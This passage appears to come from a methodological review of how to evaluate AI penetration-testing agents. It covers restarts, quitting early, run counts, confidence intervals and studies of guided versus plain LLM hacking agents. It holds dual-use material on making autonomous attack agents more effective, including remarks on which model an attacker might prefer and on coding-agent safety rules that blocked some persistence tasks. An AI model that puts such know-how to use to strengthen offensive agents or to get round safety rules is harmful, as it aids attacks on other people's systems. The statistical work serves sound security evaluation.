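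The restricted mean then counts each abandoned run as the full 50 steps, which gives 35.5 steps no matter when the agent quit. With the rough figures for the study by Bouchari and colleagues, the restricted mean is 31.5 steps for the Executor alone and 28.2 for the full design. This difference excludes the 4.1 steps that came from shorter failures and reflects only the gain from more frequent success.

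Evaluators can also track each kind of ending separately. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends treating them as competing events and censoring runs only when they reach the budget limit. In the example, 20% of the runs have succeeded by step 15, 20% have given up and 60% are still in progress. By step 50, 50% have succeeded, 20% have given up and 30% have reached the limit. The Aalen–Johansen estimator can estimate these shares even when outside interruptions censor some runs. It requires a record of when and how each run ended, but evaluations rarely keep one, according to the same paper.

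Two recent studies recorded how failed attempts ended. Of the 2,866 failed attempts at capture-the-flag challenges in *CTFusion* (2026), 45% reached the cost limit, 30% ended as "suspended" and 24% ended because the agent gave up. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% used up their budget, 25% gave up and 19% reached a limit on planning rounds. The rest ended in tool errors or forced stops.

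How failed runs ended depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95%. Treating every failure as censored would therefore have favoured Codex more than Sonnet.

Benkraouda and colleagues also tested whether agents would solve more challenges if they kept going. When prompted to persist, Codex solved only 10% to 15% of the challenges it had abandoned. Even this may overstate the effect of persistence, since a second attempt with the original prompt might have solved some of them by chance. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 let Claude Opus 4.7 solve 14% of the challenges on which it had run out of money, and GPT-5 solve 10%. The researchers conclude that a lack of skill limited the agents more than a lack of resources.

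That conclusion may not hold for newer models or larger budgets, because going from $3 to $5 is less than one doubling and AISI has seen recent models gain from much larger increases. A run that reaches the limit has failed within that budget, but evaluators should not assume that it would still have failed with a larger one.

The type of limit also matters. If an agent runs out of money after 30 steps, its run is censored at that point on a curve of success against steps. The censoring may be related to how well the run was going, because an agent in trouble may read and write more per step and so run out of money sooner. Plotting success against money spent avoids this problem, because every run then has the same limit.

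### When quitting early pays

Giving up early has no value for an agent with a single attempt and nothing else to do. It can be very valuable if the agent can start again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, there are (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. Hansen and colleagues therefore calculate the expected total as:

steps to first success = steps per success + (1 − p)/p × steps per failure

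If an agent restarts after each failure, the expected number of steps to its first success equals the mean number of steps per attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, in 10 steps, but one fails after 50 steps and the other after 20. Each fails once on average before its first success, so they need an average of 60 and 30 steps, even though their curves of success within a single attempt are identical.

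In the example with ten runs, the agent that gave up on two runs, after 12 and 15 steps, averaged 28.2 steps per attempt. At a success rate of 50%, it needs 56.4 steps on average for a first success. If it had continued both runs to the limit and still failed, it would have averaged 35.5 steps per attempt and needed 71 for a first success.

An evaluator can use the curve to test other limits. If every run had stopped after 10 steps, two of the ten would have succeeded, with an average of 9.5 steps per attempt, and the expected total would have been 47.5 steps. Stopping early reduces the expected total here, even though it lowers the success rate per attempt from 50% to 20%. But ten runs are far too few to choose a limit reliably.

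Hoos and Stützle found a similar effect with two programs for solving logical puzzles. One program's success rate levelled off at about 9% and fell behind the other's in runs longer than about 120 steps. But when that program restarted every 57 steps, it became about 24% faster than the other. Restarts help when a program tends to either succeed early or get stuck. They make no difference if the chance of success stays the same at every step, and they do harm if the program needs a long time to make progress, as the models did on The Last Ones.

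The formula also depends on who ended the failed runs. If they ended at a limit set by an evaluator, a real user might have stopped the program earlier or let it continue. Hansen and colleagues warn that the result is then likely to be too pessimistic when fewer than half the runs succeed.

Failed runs often take up most of the time, so there is a lot of time to save. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, 70% of successes came within 2 minutes and 85% within 5, while failures took six to eight times as long as successes. Outside security, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also reports that failed runs on software tasks were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks.

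When Codex failed, it was nearly always because it gave up. It had the lowest success rate of the nine models, at 45%, but also the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.86. The next cheapest, Claude Opus 4.7, cost $2.11 per solved challenge and solved 62%. Giving up probably helped keep Codex's cost low, although token prices also differ between models. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer Codex, while one who needed to break into a particular system would have reason to prefer Opus.

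*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, but that some gave up too soon. The best time to stop depends on the agent and the task, and stopping early is evidence of good judgement only if the abandoned runs had little chance of success.

### One challenge or many

The restart formula applies to repeated attempts at one challenge. Averaging over different challenges can make its result meaningless. Suppose an agent always solves one challenge in 10 steps and always fails another after 50. Across the two, it averages 30 steps per attempt and has a 50% success rate, so the formula gives 60 steps to a first success, which is wrong for both challenges.

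The challenges in the study by Bouchari and colleagues were close to this extreme. The full design solved 16 challenges in every run, 11 in none, and 3 in only some runs. The Executor alone solved 7 in only some runs. Restarts could help with challenges that were solved only some of the time, but for most challenges they would be unnecessary or fail again. Some of the failures had causes that more attempts could not fix, such as the lack of a web browser.

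Pooling different challenges can also mislead evaluators about when an agent should quit. Suppose half the challenges are easy, with a 20% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. On the first step, the average chance is 10.5%. After 20 steps, nearly all the unfinished runs are on hard challenges, so the average chance has fallen to about 1.3%. An evaluator might conclude that the agent gets worse as a run goes on and should restart, although its chance of success on each challenge has not changed.

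*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve plotting an agent's success against task length cannot by itself rule out that the risk of failure rises during a task, even if the risk appears to fall. Repeated runs provide more information because they show how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If all challenges were equally hard for an agent that succeeds half the time, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time. For the Executor in the study by Bouchari and colleagues, the figure is about 42%, which confirms that its chances of success differed greatly between challenges.

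Dividing the average steps by the success rate still makes sense for an attacker who moves on to a new target after each attempt, as long as the targets resemble the challenges in the test. It then gives the average effort per target broken into:

| Agent | Steps per success | Cost per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 63 | $1.80 | 11 minutes |
| Executor and Evaluator | 52 | $1.15 | 24 minutes |
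| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 41 | $1.00 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Code | 72 | $1.99 | 7.5 minutes |

Shorter failures are a gain here because they free the agent for the next target. The full design was the most efficient of the four by steps and cost, but the least efficient by time.

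## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Success curves and average step counts vary from one set of runs to another, even with the same agent. A difference between a guided and an unguided agent is therefore informative only if it is larger than we would expect between two sets of runs of the same agent.

### Training runs and evaluation episodes

Chance determines a learning agent's initial neural network weights and the random actions it tries while exploring, so training the same design twice can produce different policies. After training, the same policy can still succeed in one episode and fail in the next by chance.

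*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares testing a learning algorithm to studying rats in a maze. The algorithm is like a subspecies, and each trained agent is like one rat. A researcher who sends a single rat through the maze 50 times learns a lot about that rat but little about the subspecies.

Programs generate random numbers from an initial number called a seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical agents, each scoring 18.43. With five different seeds, the scores averaged 18.08 and had a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the average. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but the result may still be unusual compared with those from other seeds.

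The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. If an evaluator trains an agent *R* times and tests each trained agent in *E* episodes, it is:

standard error = √(σ_T² / R + σ_E² / (R × E))

Here σ_T is the standard deviation between trainings, and σ_E is the standard deviation between episodes of one trained agent. Suppose σ_T is 20 steps and σ_E is 50 steps.

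| Trainings | Episodes per training | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 steps |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20.0 steps |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 9.5 steps |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 6.7 steps |

With a single training run, 5,000 evaluation episodes are hardly better than 50. Spreading the same 50 episodes over ten training runs cuts the error by more than half.

### One agent trained twice?

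The reward-machine experiment may accidentally show how much chance affects results. Its two reward-only agents differed only in which machine calculated their rewards. If the same interaction always earns the same reward, as Li and colleagues argue, and this holds across both machines, the two were the same agent trained twice. Yet in evaluation on the chain network, one needed 29.76 steps on average and the other 767.46.

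| Difference in mean steps, chain network | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two reward-only agents | 156 | 738 |
| Between guided and reward-only, four-stage machine | 189 | 6 |
| Between guided and reward-only, five-stage machine | 114 | 746 |

Either the rewards differed, or chance variation between training runs can be as large as the apparent effect of guidance. If the rewards were equal, each reward-only agent is a valid baseline for both guided agents. The four-stage guided agent needed 186 steps per training episode, half as many as one baseline but only 15% fewer than the other.

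The 50 evaluation episodes cannot show how often training produces a bad policy. If the worse agent failed in about half of them, as its average suggests, its true average was probably between 560 and 970 steps, so its policy was clearly bad. But one bad policy in two training runs is consistent with training failing anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time.

The rewards may have differed. Li and colleagues call the second machine's reward rules "similar" to the first's. Both machines give the same amounts, but only when they are at the privilege stage. If an agent finds a password for a computer it already knows about, the four-stage machine moves on to the connection stage, but the five-stage machine may not advance until the agent discovers a new computer. In that case, if the agent then connects and raises its privileges, only the four-stage machine gives a reward. However, the guided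 agent with the five-stage machine would have missed the same rewards, and it learned well.

The study mentions no repeated training that could settle the question, but one could run the same recorded episodes through both machines and compare the rewards. If the rewards match, the difference between the reward-only agents was due to chance. Either way, the next step would be to train all four agents many times. Training each agent 30 times on the chain network would take about 2.7 million steps in total, roughly as many as two training runs in the later study by Potteiger and colleagues.

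The evidence for guidance is stronger on the mesh network. The reward-only agents' median step counts differed by only 34 in training and 31 in evaluation, while the guided agents' medians were lower than their baselines' by 41 to 85 steps in training and 94 to 130 in evaluation. On both networks, both guided agents did better than both reward-only agents. If all four were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in six on each network, or one time in 36 on both. Guidance therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

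### How much trained agents vary

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The groups looked like different algorithms, with a *p*-value of 0.0016, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real difference. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, some with more extreme differences than others, so this result doesn't show how often such a difference would occur. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

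In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They estimated that a reliable median score would take 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Even with 100 runs, repeating the experiment could change the result by 20%. They recommend an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, because it needs fewer runs.

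That average can hide the failures that matter in the reward-machine experiment. Patterson and colleagues found that deep Q-learning, the method the reward-only agents used, occasionally failed completely in nearly every environment they tested. Some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. In one environment, about 5% of training runs went badly wrong, so a set of ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of these failures. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

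Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found the same problem in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using 100 training runs per task. On one task, 30% of the runs with a popular algorithm failed while most of the others did well, so the average described almost none of them. Tanaka and Mahmood also warn against using a confidence interval to show how much agents vary. The interval shows uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks with more runs even though the agents vary just as much.

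More runs cannot make up for a weak baseline. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of two learning methods, with 30 runs instead of five. The newer method did worse than published until they added an exploration phase that the original paper had not mentioned. They came closest to the published results when they also selected the best five of the 30 runs, a step they took only to reproduce those results. When they tuned the older method properly and left the exploration phase out of both, the older method did at least as well as the newer one.

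Penetration-testing research has improved on some of these points. In *Learning Robust Penetration-Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) tuned each of five methods over 250 trials, then trained it with five new seeds on networks that changed every episode. An agent given a running record of everything it had discovered learned about twice as fast as the next best and four times as fast as the rest. Five seeds are still few, but such a large difference is easier to trust than a gain of six steps from one training run.

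### Language-model agents vary too

A language-model agent with fixed weights has no training runs to repeat, but its attempts at the same task still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in how a model picks its next token. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

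A rough formula gives the number of runs each agent needs:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The formula gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36, which matches the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so even 9 runs require 4,500 attempts per agent.

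In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results varied between pairings. A comparison based on three runs each would have favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time, and reliable comparisons would have taken about 39 to 113 runs per pairing. Results on hacking tasks may vary more or less than on this one, so evaluators should measure σ in a small pilot test.

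### Is 53 out of 90 better than 45?

In the study of 30 web challenges by Bouchari and colleagues, the single Executor succeeded in 45 of 90 runs and the full design in 53, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 90 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 90) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from −6 to +23 points, so the full design could be much better or slightly worse. Evaluators would need about 490 independent runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference the size of the measured one.

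The three runs on each challenge were not independent, however, because an agent that has solved a challenge once is likely to solve it again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 78% of the variation in one model's results came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between repeated runs. Repeated runs vary more when many tasks are at the edge of an agent's ability. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent ran 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

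If *m* is the number of runs per challenge and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same challenge, the number of runs is worth only this many independent ones:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The web-challenge results imply a correlation of about 0.78 between repeat runs on the same challenge, averaged over the two agents. At that correlation, 90 runs are equivalent to about 35 independent runs. Even unlimited runs on the same 30 challenges could not be equivalent to more than about 38. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent would do on other challenges should therefore add challenges instead of repeats.

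Pairing can recover much of the lost precision. Because both agents attempted the same challenges, the evaluator can calculate the difference on each one and average those differences, which largely cancels out the effect of challenge difficulty. The result depends on how the agents compared on each challenge, which the totals do not show. If both agents solved the same 19 challenges at least once, the published counts would be consistent with the full design doing better on six challenges and worse on none, or better on seven and worse on three.

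| How the evaluator treats the runs | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| All runs independent | −6 to +23 points |
| Correlated runs, no pairing | −14 to +32 points |
| Paired, better on six challenges and worse on none | +2 to +16 points |
| Paired, better on seven challenges and worse on three | −3 to +21 points |

The improvement in the third row is probably real, but the one in the fourth could be chance. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each challenge as well as the totals.

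Evaluators can also pair learning agents by giving both the same random conditions. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the comparison needs a fifth as many runs as an unpaired one. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If both shared one seed, a guided agent with several neural networks would use more random numbers to set its initial weights and would then face different events from its baseline.

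### When an agent never succeeds

If an agent has a true success rate of *p*, it fails *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
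| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten failures in ten runs are weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task or that guidance does not help. A guided agent with a 20% success rate would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

Correlation between repeated runs also affects the upper limit on the success rate. If all 90 runs over 30 challenges fail, the limit is 3.3% assuming the runs are independent. If repeated runs of a challenge always gave the same result, the 90 runs would count as only 30 independent ones, and the limit for similar new challenges would be 9.5%.

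### How best-of-three scores flatter erratic agents

Some evaluators count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the challenges and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every attempt at every challenge. Both succeed in half their runs, but the best-of-three score is 50% for the consistent agent and 87.5% for the erratic one. If a challenge counts only when all three attempts succeed, the scores are 50% and 12.5%.

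With *c* successes in *m* attempts at a challenge, evaluators can estimate both scores for *k* attempts:

at least one success = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all successes = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Four successes in ten attempts give a single-attempt rate of 40%, a best-of-three score of 83% and an all-three score of 3%.

An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same tasks. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent solved 47 of 107 planning and optimisation tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an office task, but one of them scored 0.10 in another run.

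A best-of-three score can therefore hide a real benefit of guidance or show a false one. If guidance makes an agent more consistent on challenges it could already solve, its best-of-three score may hardly change. If guidance makes it more erratic, the score can rise even though the agent succeeds no more often. The average success per attempt should be the main measure of the effect of guidance, with the other two scores reported alongside it. Best-of-three is useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve with three tries.

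Keeping only the best training run causes a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm had appeared better than another because its developers reported maximum scores. The ranking reversed when both were scored the same way.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator can report means or medians, training or evaluation results, and any of several networks and step limits. If guidance has no effect and the evaluator tries five independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will show an apparent effect. Patterson and colleagues warn against choosing the measure on which a new algorithm looks best and then presenting it as the original hypothesis.

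The simplest protection against false alarms is to write down the main measure, the number of runs and the method of analysis before the test. If several comparisons are equally important, the evaluator can divide the 5% significance threshold equally among them, so that each of five comparisons is tested at 1%. The plan should also rule out adding runs until the result looks convincing, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

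The evaluator should also state which runs to exclude. Patterson and colleagues advise against replacing a training run just because it went badly, since the failure may be a property of the algorithm. The exclusion rules should also cover unusually good runs. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing them hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages but lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. In a security test, the equivalent might be a run in which the agent gets the flag through a mistake in the test setup. The evaluator should decide how to count such a run before knowing which agent it would help.

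## Does guidance help language-model agents when all else is equal?

In studies that keep the language model fixed, guidance usually helps, but the benefit ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model, what else the harness provides, and how much the guidance reveals about the target. Most of these studies are small, and several changed more than one thing at once.

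### Hints and techniques

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested whether language models small enough for a single consumer graphics card could raise their privileges on a Linux machine. Each of the 12 tasks had its own virtual machine with one planted weakness. The agent started with an ordinary user's account and succeeded if it took full control or found the administrator's password. Each model had three runs per task, with a limit of 40 rounds, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded.

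For each task, some agents received a hint about which part of the system was vulnerable, but not how to exploit it. The researchers also added five engineering techniques to the harness: reasoning before acting, looking up security reference material, following a checklist, shortening the record of earlier commands, and analysing the latest output in a separate call to the model.

| Model | Neither | Hints only | Techniques only | Both |
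|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human tester (earlier study) | 75% | 91% | – | – |

Hints or techniques alone did little for Qwen and Llama 8B, but with both, each model solved eight of the 12 tasks. The run records suggest that the hints showed the models where to look and the techniques helped them act on what they found. With hints alone, Qwen often found the part of the system named in the hint but never turned this into a useful command.

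With only 12 tasks, chance could explain some of these differences. GPT-4o solved three more tasks with hints and lost none. If hints had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way 25% of the time. With the techniques already in place, Qwen and Llama 8B solved six more tasks with hints and lost none, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The evidence for hints is therefore stronger for the small models with techniques than for GPT-4o.

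Best-of-three scores also make the agents look more reliable than they were. In a follow-up experiment, Probst and colleagues gave hints to Llama 8B and tried different combinations of the techniques. The best combination solved eight tasks, but it succeeded in fewer than half of its individual runs.

The researchers describe the small models as matching GPT-4o because all three reached 67% with hints, but only the small models also had the techniques. The result shows that a small model with a better harness can match a larger one in a simple harness, but not that the models are equally capable.

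### Interactions

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. With two factors that are each on or off, the interaction is:

interaction = (both − techniques only) − (hints only − neither)

For Llama 8B, hints added six tasks with the techniques on (from 2 to 8) and one with them off (from 1 to 2), a difference of five tasks, or about 42 percentage points. Averaged over the five models that ran in all four conditions, hints added 5.2 tasks with the techniques on and 1.4 with them off.

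Only a crossed design, which tests every combination of the factors, would have shown this. An evaluator who added hints and techniques separately to the plain Llama agent would have found a gain of one task from each, and might have expected the agent to solve three tasks with both, but it solved eight. An evaluator who started with the complete agent and removed one part at a time would have found that the agent solved six fewer tasks without either the hints or the techniques, though adding both had gained only seven.

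Not every pair of factors interacts. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tested two additions to a GPT-4o agent. One corrected made-up names of attack tools by checking them against a database of 3,253 real ones. The other kept a short record of earlier commands and whether they had worked. The agent attacked seven services on a deliberately vulnerable machine, ten times each, with up to 30 iterations per attack stage.

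| | No name correction | Name correction |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 38 of 70 | 46 of 70 |
| Record | 50 of 70 | 59 of 70 |

Name correction added eight successful runs without the record and nine with it, an interaction of only one run. Name correction and the record probably prevented different errors, whereas the small models in the other study needed both a place to look and the ability to act on it.

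An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With the same number of runs per agent, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. Measuring it as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs per agent and twice as many agents, or four times as many runs in total. Even if all 280 runs of APT-Agent were independent, the 95% interval for the interaction would extend from about −20 to +23 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no interaction and with a fairly large one.

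### An attack tree written by experts

In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter form of guidance. They built a tree of 30 attack techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and specified which techniques could follow each one. The model chose its next task from these techniques, and ordinary program code recorded which tasks were finished. If a task failed, the model went back and chose another.

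The baseline was PentestGPT, an earlier system in which the model writes and updates its own task tree. In both systems, a person ran the commands the model suggested. The test covered ten practice machines with 103 subtasks in total.

| Model | Subtasks completed with its own tree | Subtasks completed with the experts' tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
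| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The fixed tree helped the two weaker models a great deal, but GPT-4 completed only three more subtasks with it. The baseline agents also had a tree, which they wrote themselves, so the comparison measures the difference between two kinds of structure. The trees differed in more than the expert knowledge built into the fixed one. With its own tree, Gemini kept recommending the same initial scan after the tester had supplied the results. The fixed tree may have helped mainly because program code kept track of progress. To separate this effect from that of the experts' knowledge, an evaluator could let the model write its own tree but have program code store it and mark finished tasks.

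Nakano and colleagues also report 55.9% fewer queries to the model on average. This figure is hard to interpret for the weaker models, because their baseline runs ended early and the count stopped at the last subtask completed. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-4, which finished the same five machines with either tree. It needed 743 queries with its own tree and 266 with the experts', a reduction of 64%. But some of the saved queries were probably record-keeping, because the baseline repeatedly prompted the model to rewrite the tree.

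The study gives only one result for each model and machine, so it does not show how much results would vary between runs. The tester could also decide whether a task was complete, which may have given the guided agent some human judgement. These problems could easily explain GPT-4's three extra subtasks, but they could hardly explain a gain of more than 55 points.

### The same tasks in fewer rounds

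A more recent paper, *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the researchers' web-hacking agent, Intentest, with and without one source of guidance, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Intentest is built around a graph of confirmed facts and the lines of attack they make possible. The guidance came from a module that compares the current facts with patterns from earlier attacks and recommends what to try next. The researchers ran both versions on 34 capture-the-flag challenges, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and a limit of 40 rounds.

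Both versions solved the same 30 challenges. The table gives the average number of rounds they needed.

| Difficulty | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 18.3 | 9.4 |
| All solved challenges | 11 | 7 |

Comparing only successful runs is fair here because the solved challenges were the same. Failed runs lasted slightly longer with recommendations, 34 rounds instead of 31. If each failure counts as the full 40 rounds, recommendations reduce the average over all the challenges from 14.3 rounds to 10.9, or about 24%.

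The recommendations might have raised the success rate at a smaller budget. With a limit of 12 rounds, for instance, the agent without recommendations would probably have failed many of the hard challenges that it eventually solved. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure the cost of the model calls, so fewer rounds may not mean proportionally lower costs.

The version without recommendations still had the graph of facts, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one kind of guidance to another. The researchers credit the graph with the agent's ability to solve the challenges at all, but they could not test this directly because removing the graph would have meant rebuilding the agent.

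### A planner that calculates

A classical planner works out a plan from formal rules about what each action requires and achieves. On the three-machine network described at the start, attacking the office computer requires control of the web server and a completed scan of the office computer, and it results in control of the office computer. The planner can calculate the whole six-step route to the database from rules like this, without relying on a language model's memory or reasoning.

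Like attack graphs, traditional planners need a complete description of the network in advance. CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, uses a language model to turn each new discovery into a formal fact and update the expected effects of actions. The planner then chooses the next step, and a language-model agent carries it out.

CheckMate's success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's, and it cut both time and cost by more than half. Both systems used the same underlying model, according to *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026).

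However, the planner both ordered tasks and supplied predefined actions with details of how to run specialised tools, so the model did not have to work these out by trial and error. An evaluator could measure how much the planning itself contributed by giving Claude Code the same tool instructions in ordinary documentation.

### An expert's plan or the agent's own

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running an agent on a small Windows company network. In the expert-defined mode, the agent followed a fixed list of tasks. In the self-scaffolded mode, it wrote its own list before starting. In the fully autonomous mode, it also lacked the background facts and corrective feedback available in the other modes. The table shows tasks completed in the simpler of two scenarios.

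| Model | Fully autonomous | Self-scaffolded | Expert-defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 11 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not reported | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 |

These completion rates are not comparable because the agents chose their own tasks in two of the modes, and an agent could raise its rate by listing many easy ones. In the autonomous mode, Sonnet completed 80% of its list without reaching the protected file that was the goal. Opus failed to find the administrator's credentials, one of the tasks it had set itself, but reached the file by another route.

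If success means reaching the file, Opus succeeded with both its own plan and the expert's. The expert's plan cut the attack from 582,000 tokens and 82 minutes to 162,000 tokens and 30 minutes. In the harder scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks, even with the expert's plan.

Mamun and colleagues selected the best of several runs for each entry, so the results are weak evidence of how often each mode works. They checked the automatic judge's verdicts by hand only in the expert-defined runs. If the judge was less accurate with the agents' own success criteria, some of the differences between modes could come from scoring errors.

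### How well plain agents do

Several comparisons suggest that a capable general-purpose agent needs little special structure. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* evaluated earlier systems, many of which used task trees, task graphs or similar structures, on a set of vulnerable software packages. Unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better than all of them. The comparison was between whole systems, so it does not show that the structures were useless, but they were not enough to match a good agent.

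Wang and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they ran every system on the same model. Claude Code solved 14 of the 34 challenges, while four systems built for penetration testing solved 3, 10, 12 and 15. One of the four, VulnBot, followed a preset routine regardless of the target and repeated stages it had already completed. Guidance like this can waste effort that an unguided agent would spend on the problem.

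Intentest solved 30 challenges, including nine of the 12 hard ones, while Claude Code solved none of the hard ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that a specialised design can still matter with a recent model. But part of the gap may come from the instructions, because Claude Code's prompt allowed it to give up, and it stopped after about 20 of the 40 available rounds on the hard challenges. A matched test would give both agents the same instructions about when to quit.

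The APT-Agent study also included PentestGPT, which uses a task tree. With the same GPT-4o model, PentestGPT succeeded in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 38 for APT-Agent without either of its additions. The researchers counted any PentestGPT run with more than three human interventions as a failure, which may have disadvantaged it. Even so, having a task tree mattered less than the rest of the harness.

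*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple harness, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with two commercial coding agents. In each of its 203 tasks, an agent must keep its access to a computer after events such as restarts and changes of login details. Each combination of model and harness had three runs per task, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded.

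| Model | Simple harness | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64 of 203 (31.5%) | 66 of 203 (32.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 of 203 (42.4%) | 81 of 181 (44.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 of 203 (40.4%) | 86 of 197 (43.7%) |

GLM-5.2 performs almost equally well with both harnesses on identical tasks. For the other two models, Chen and colleagues left out tasks that the coding agent's safety rules had blocked in all three runs. If blocked tasks count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 39.9% of the tasks with the coding agent, slightly fewer than with the simple harness. To estimate how useful the coding agent would be without those rules, the evaluator should score both harnesses on the same 181 tasks.

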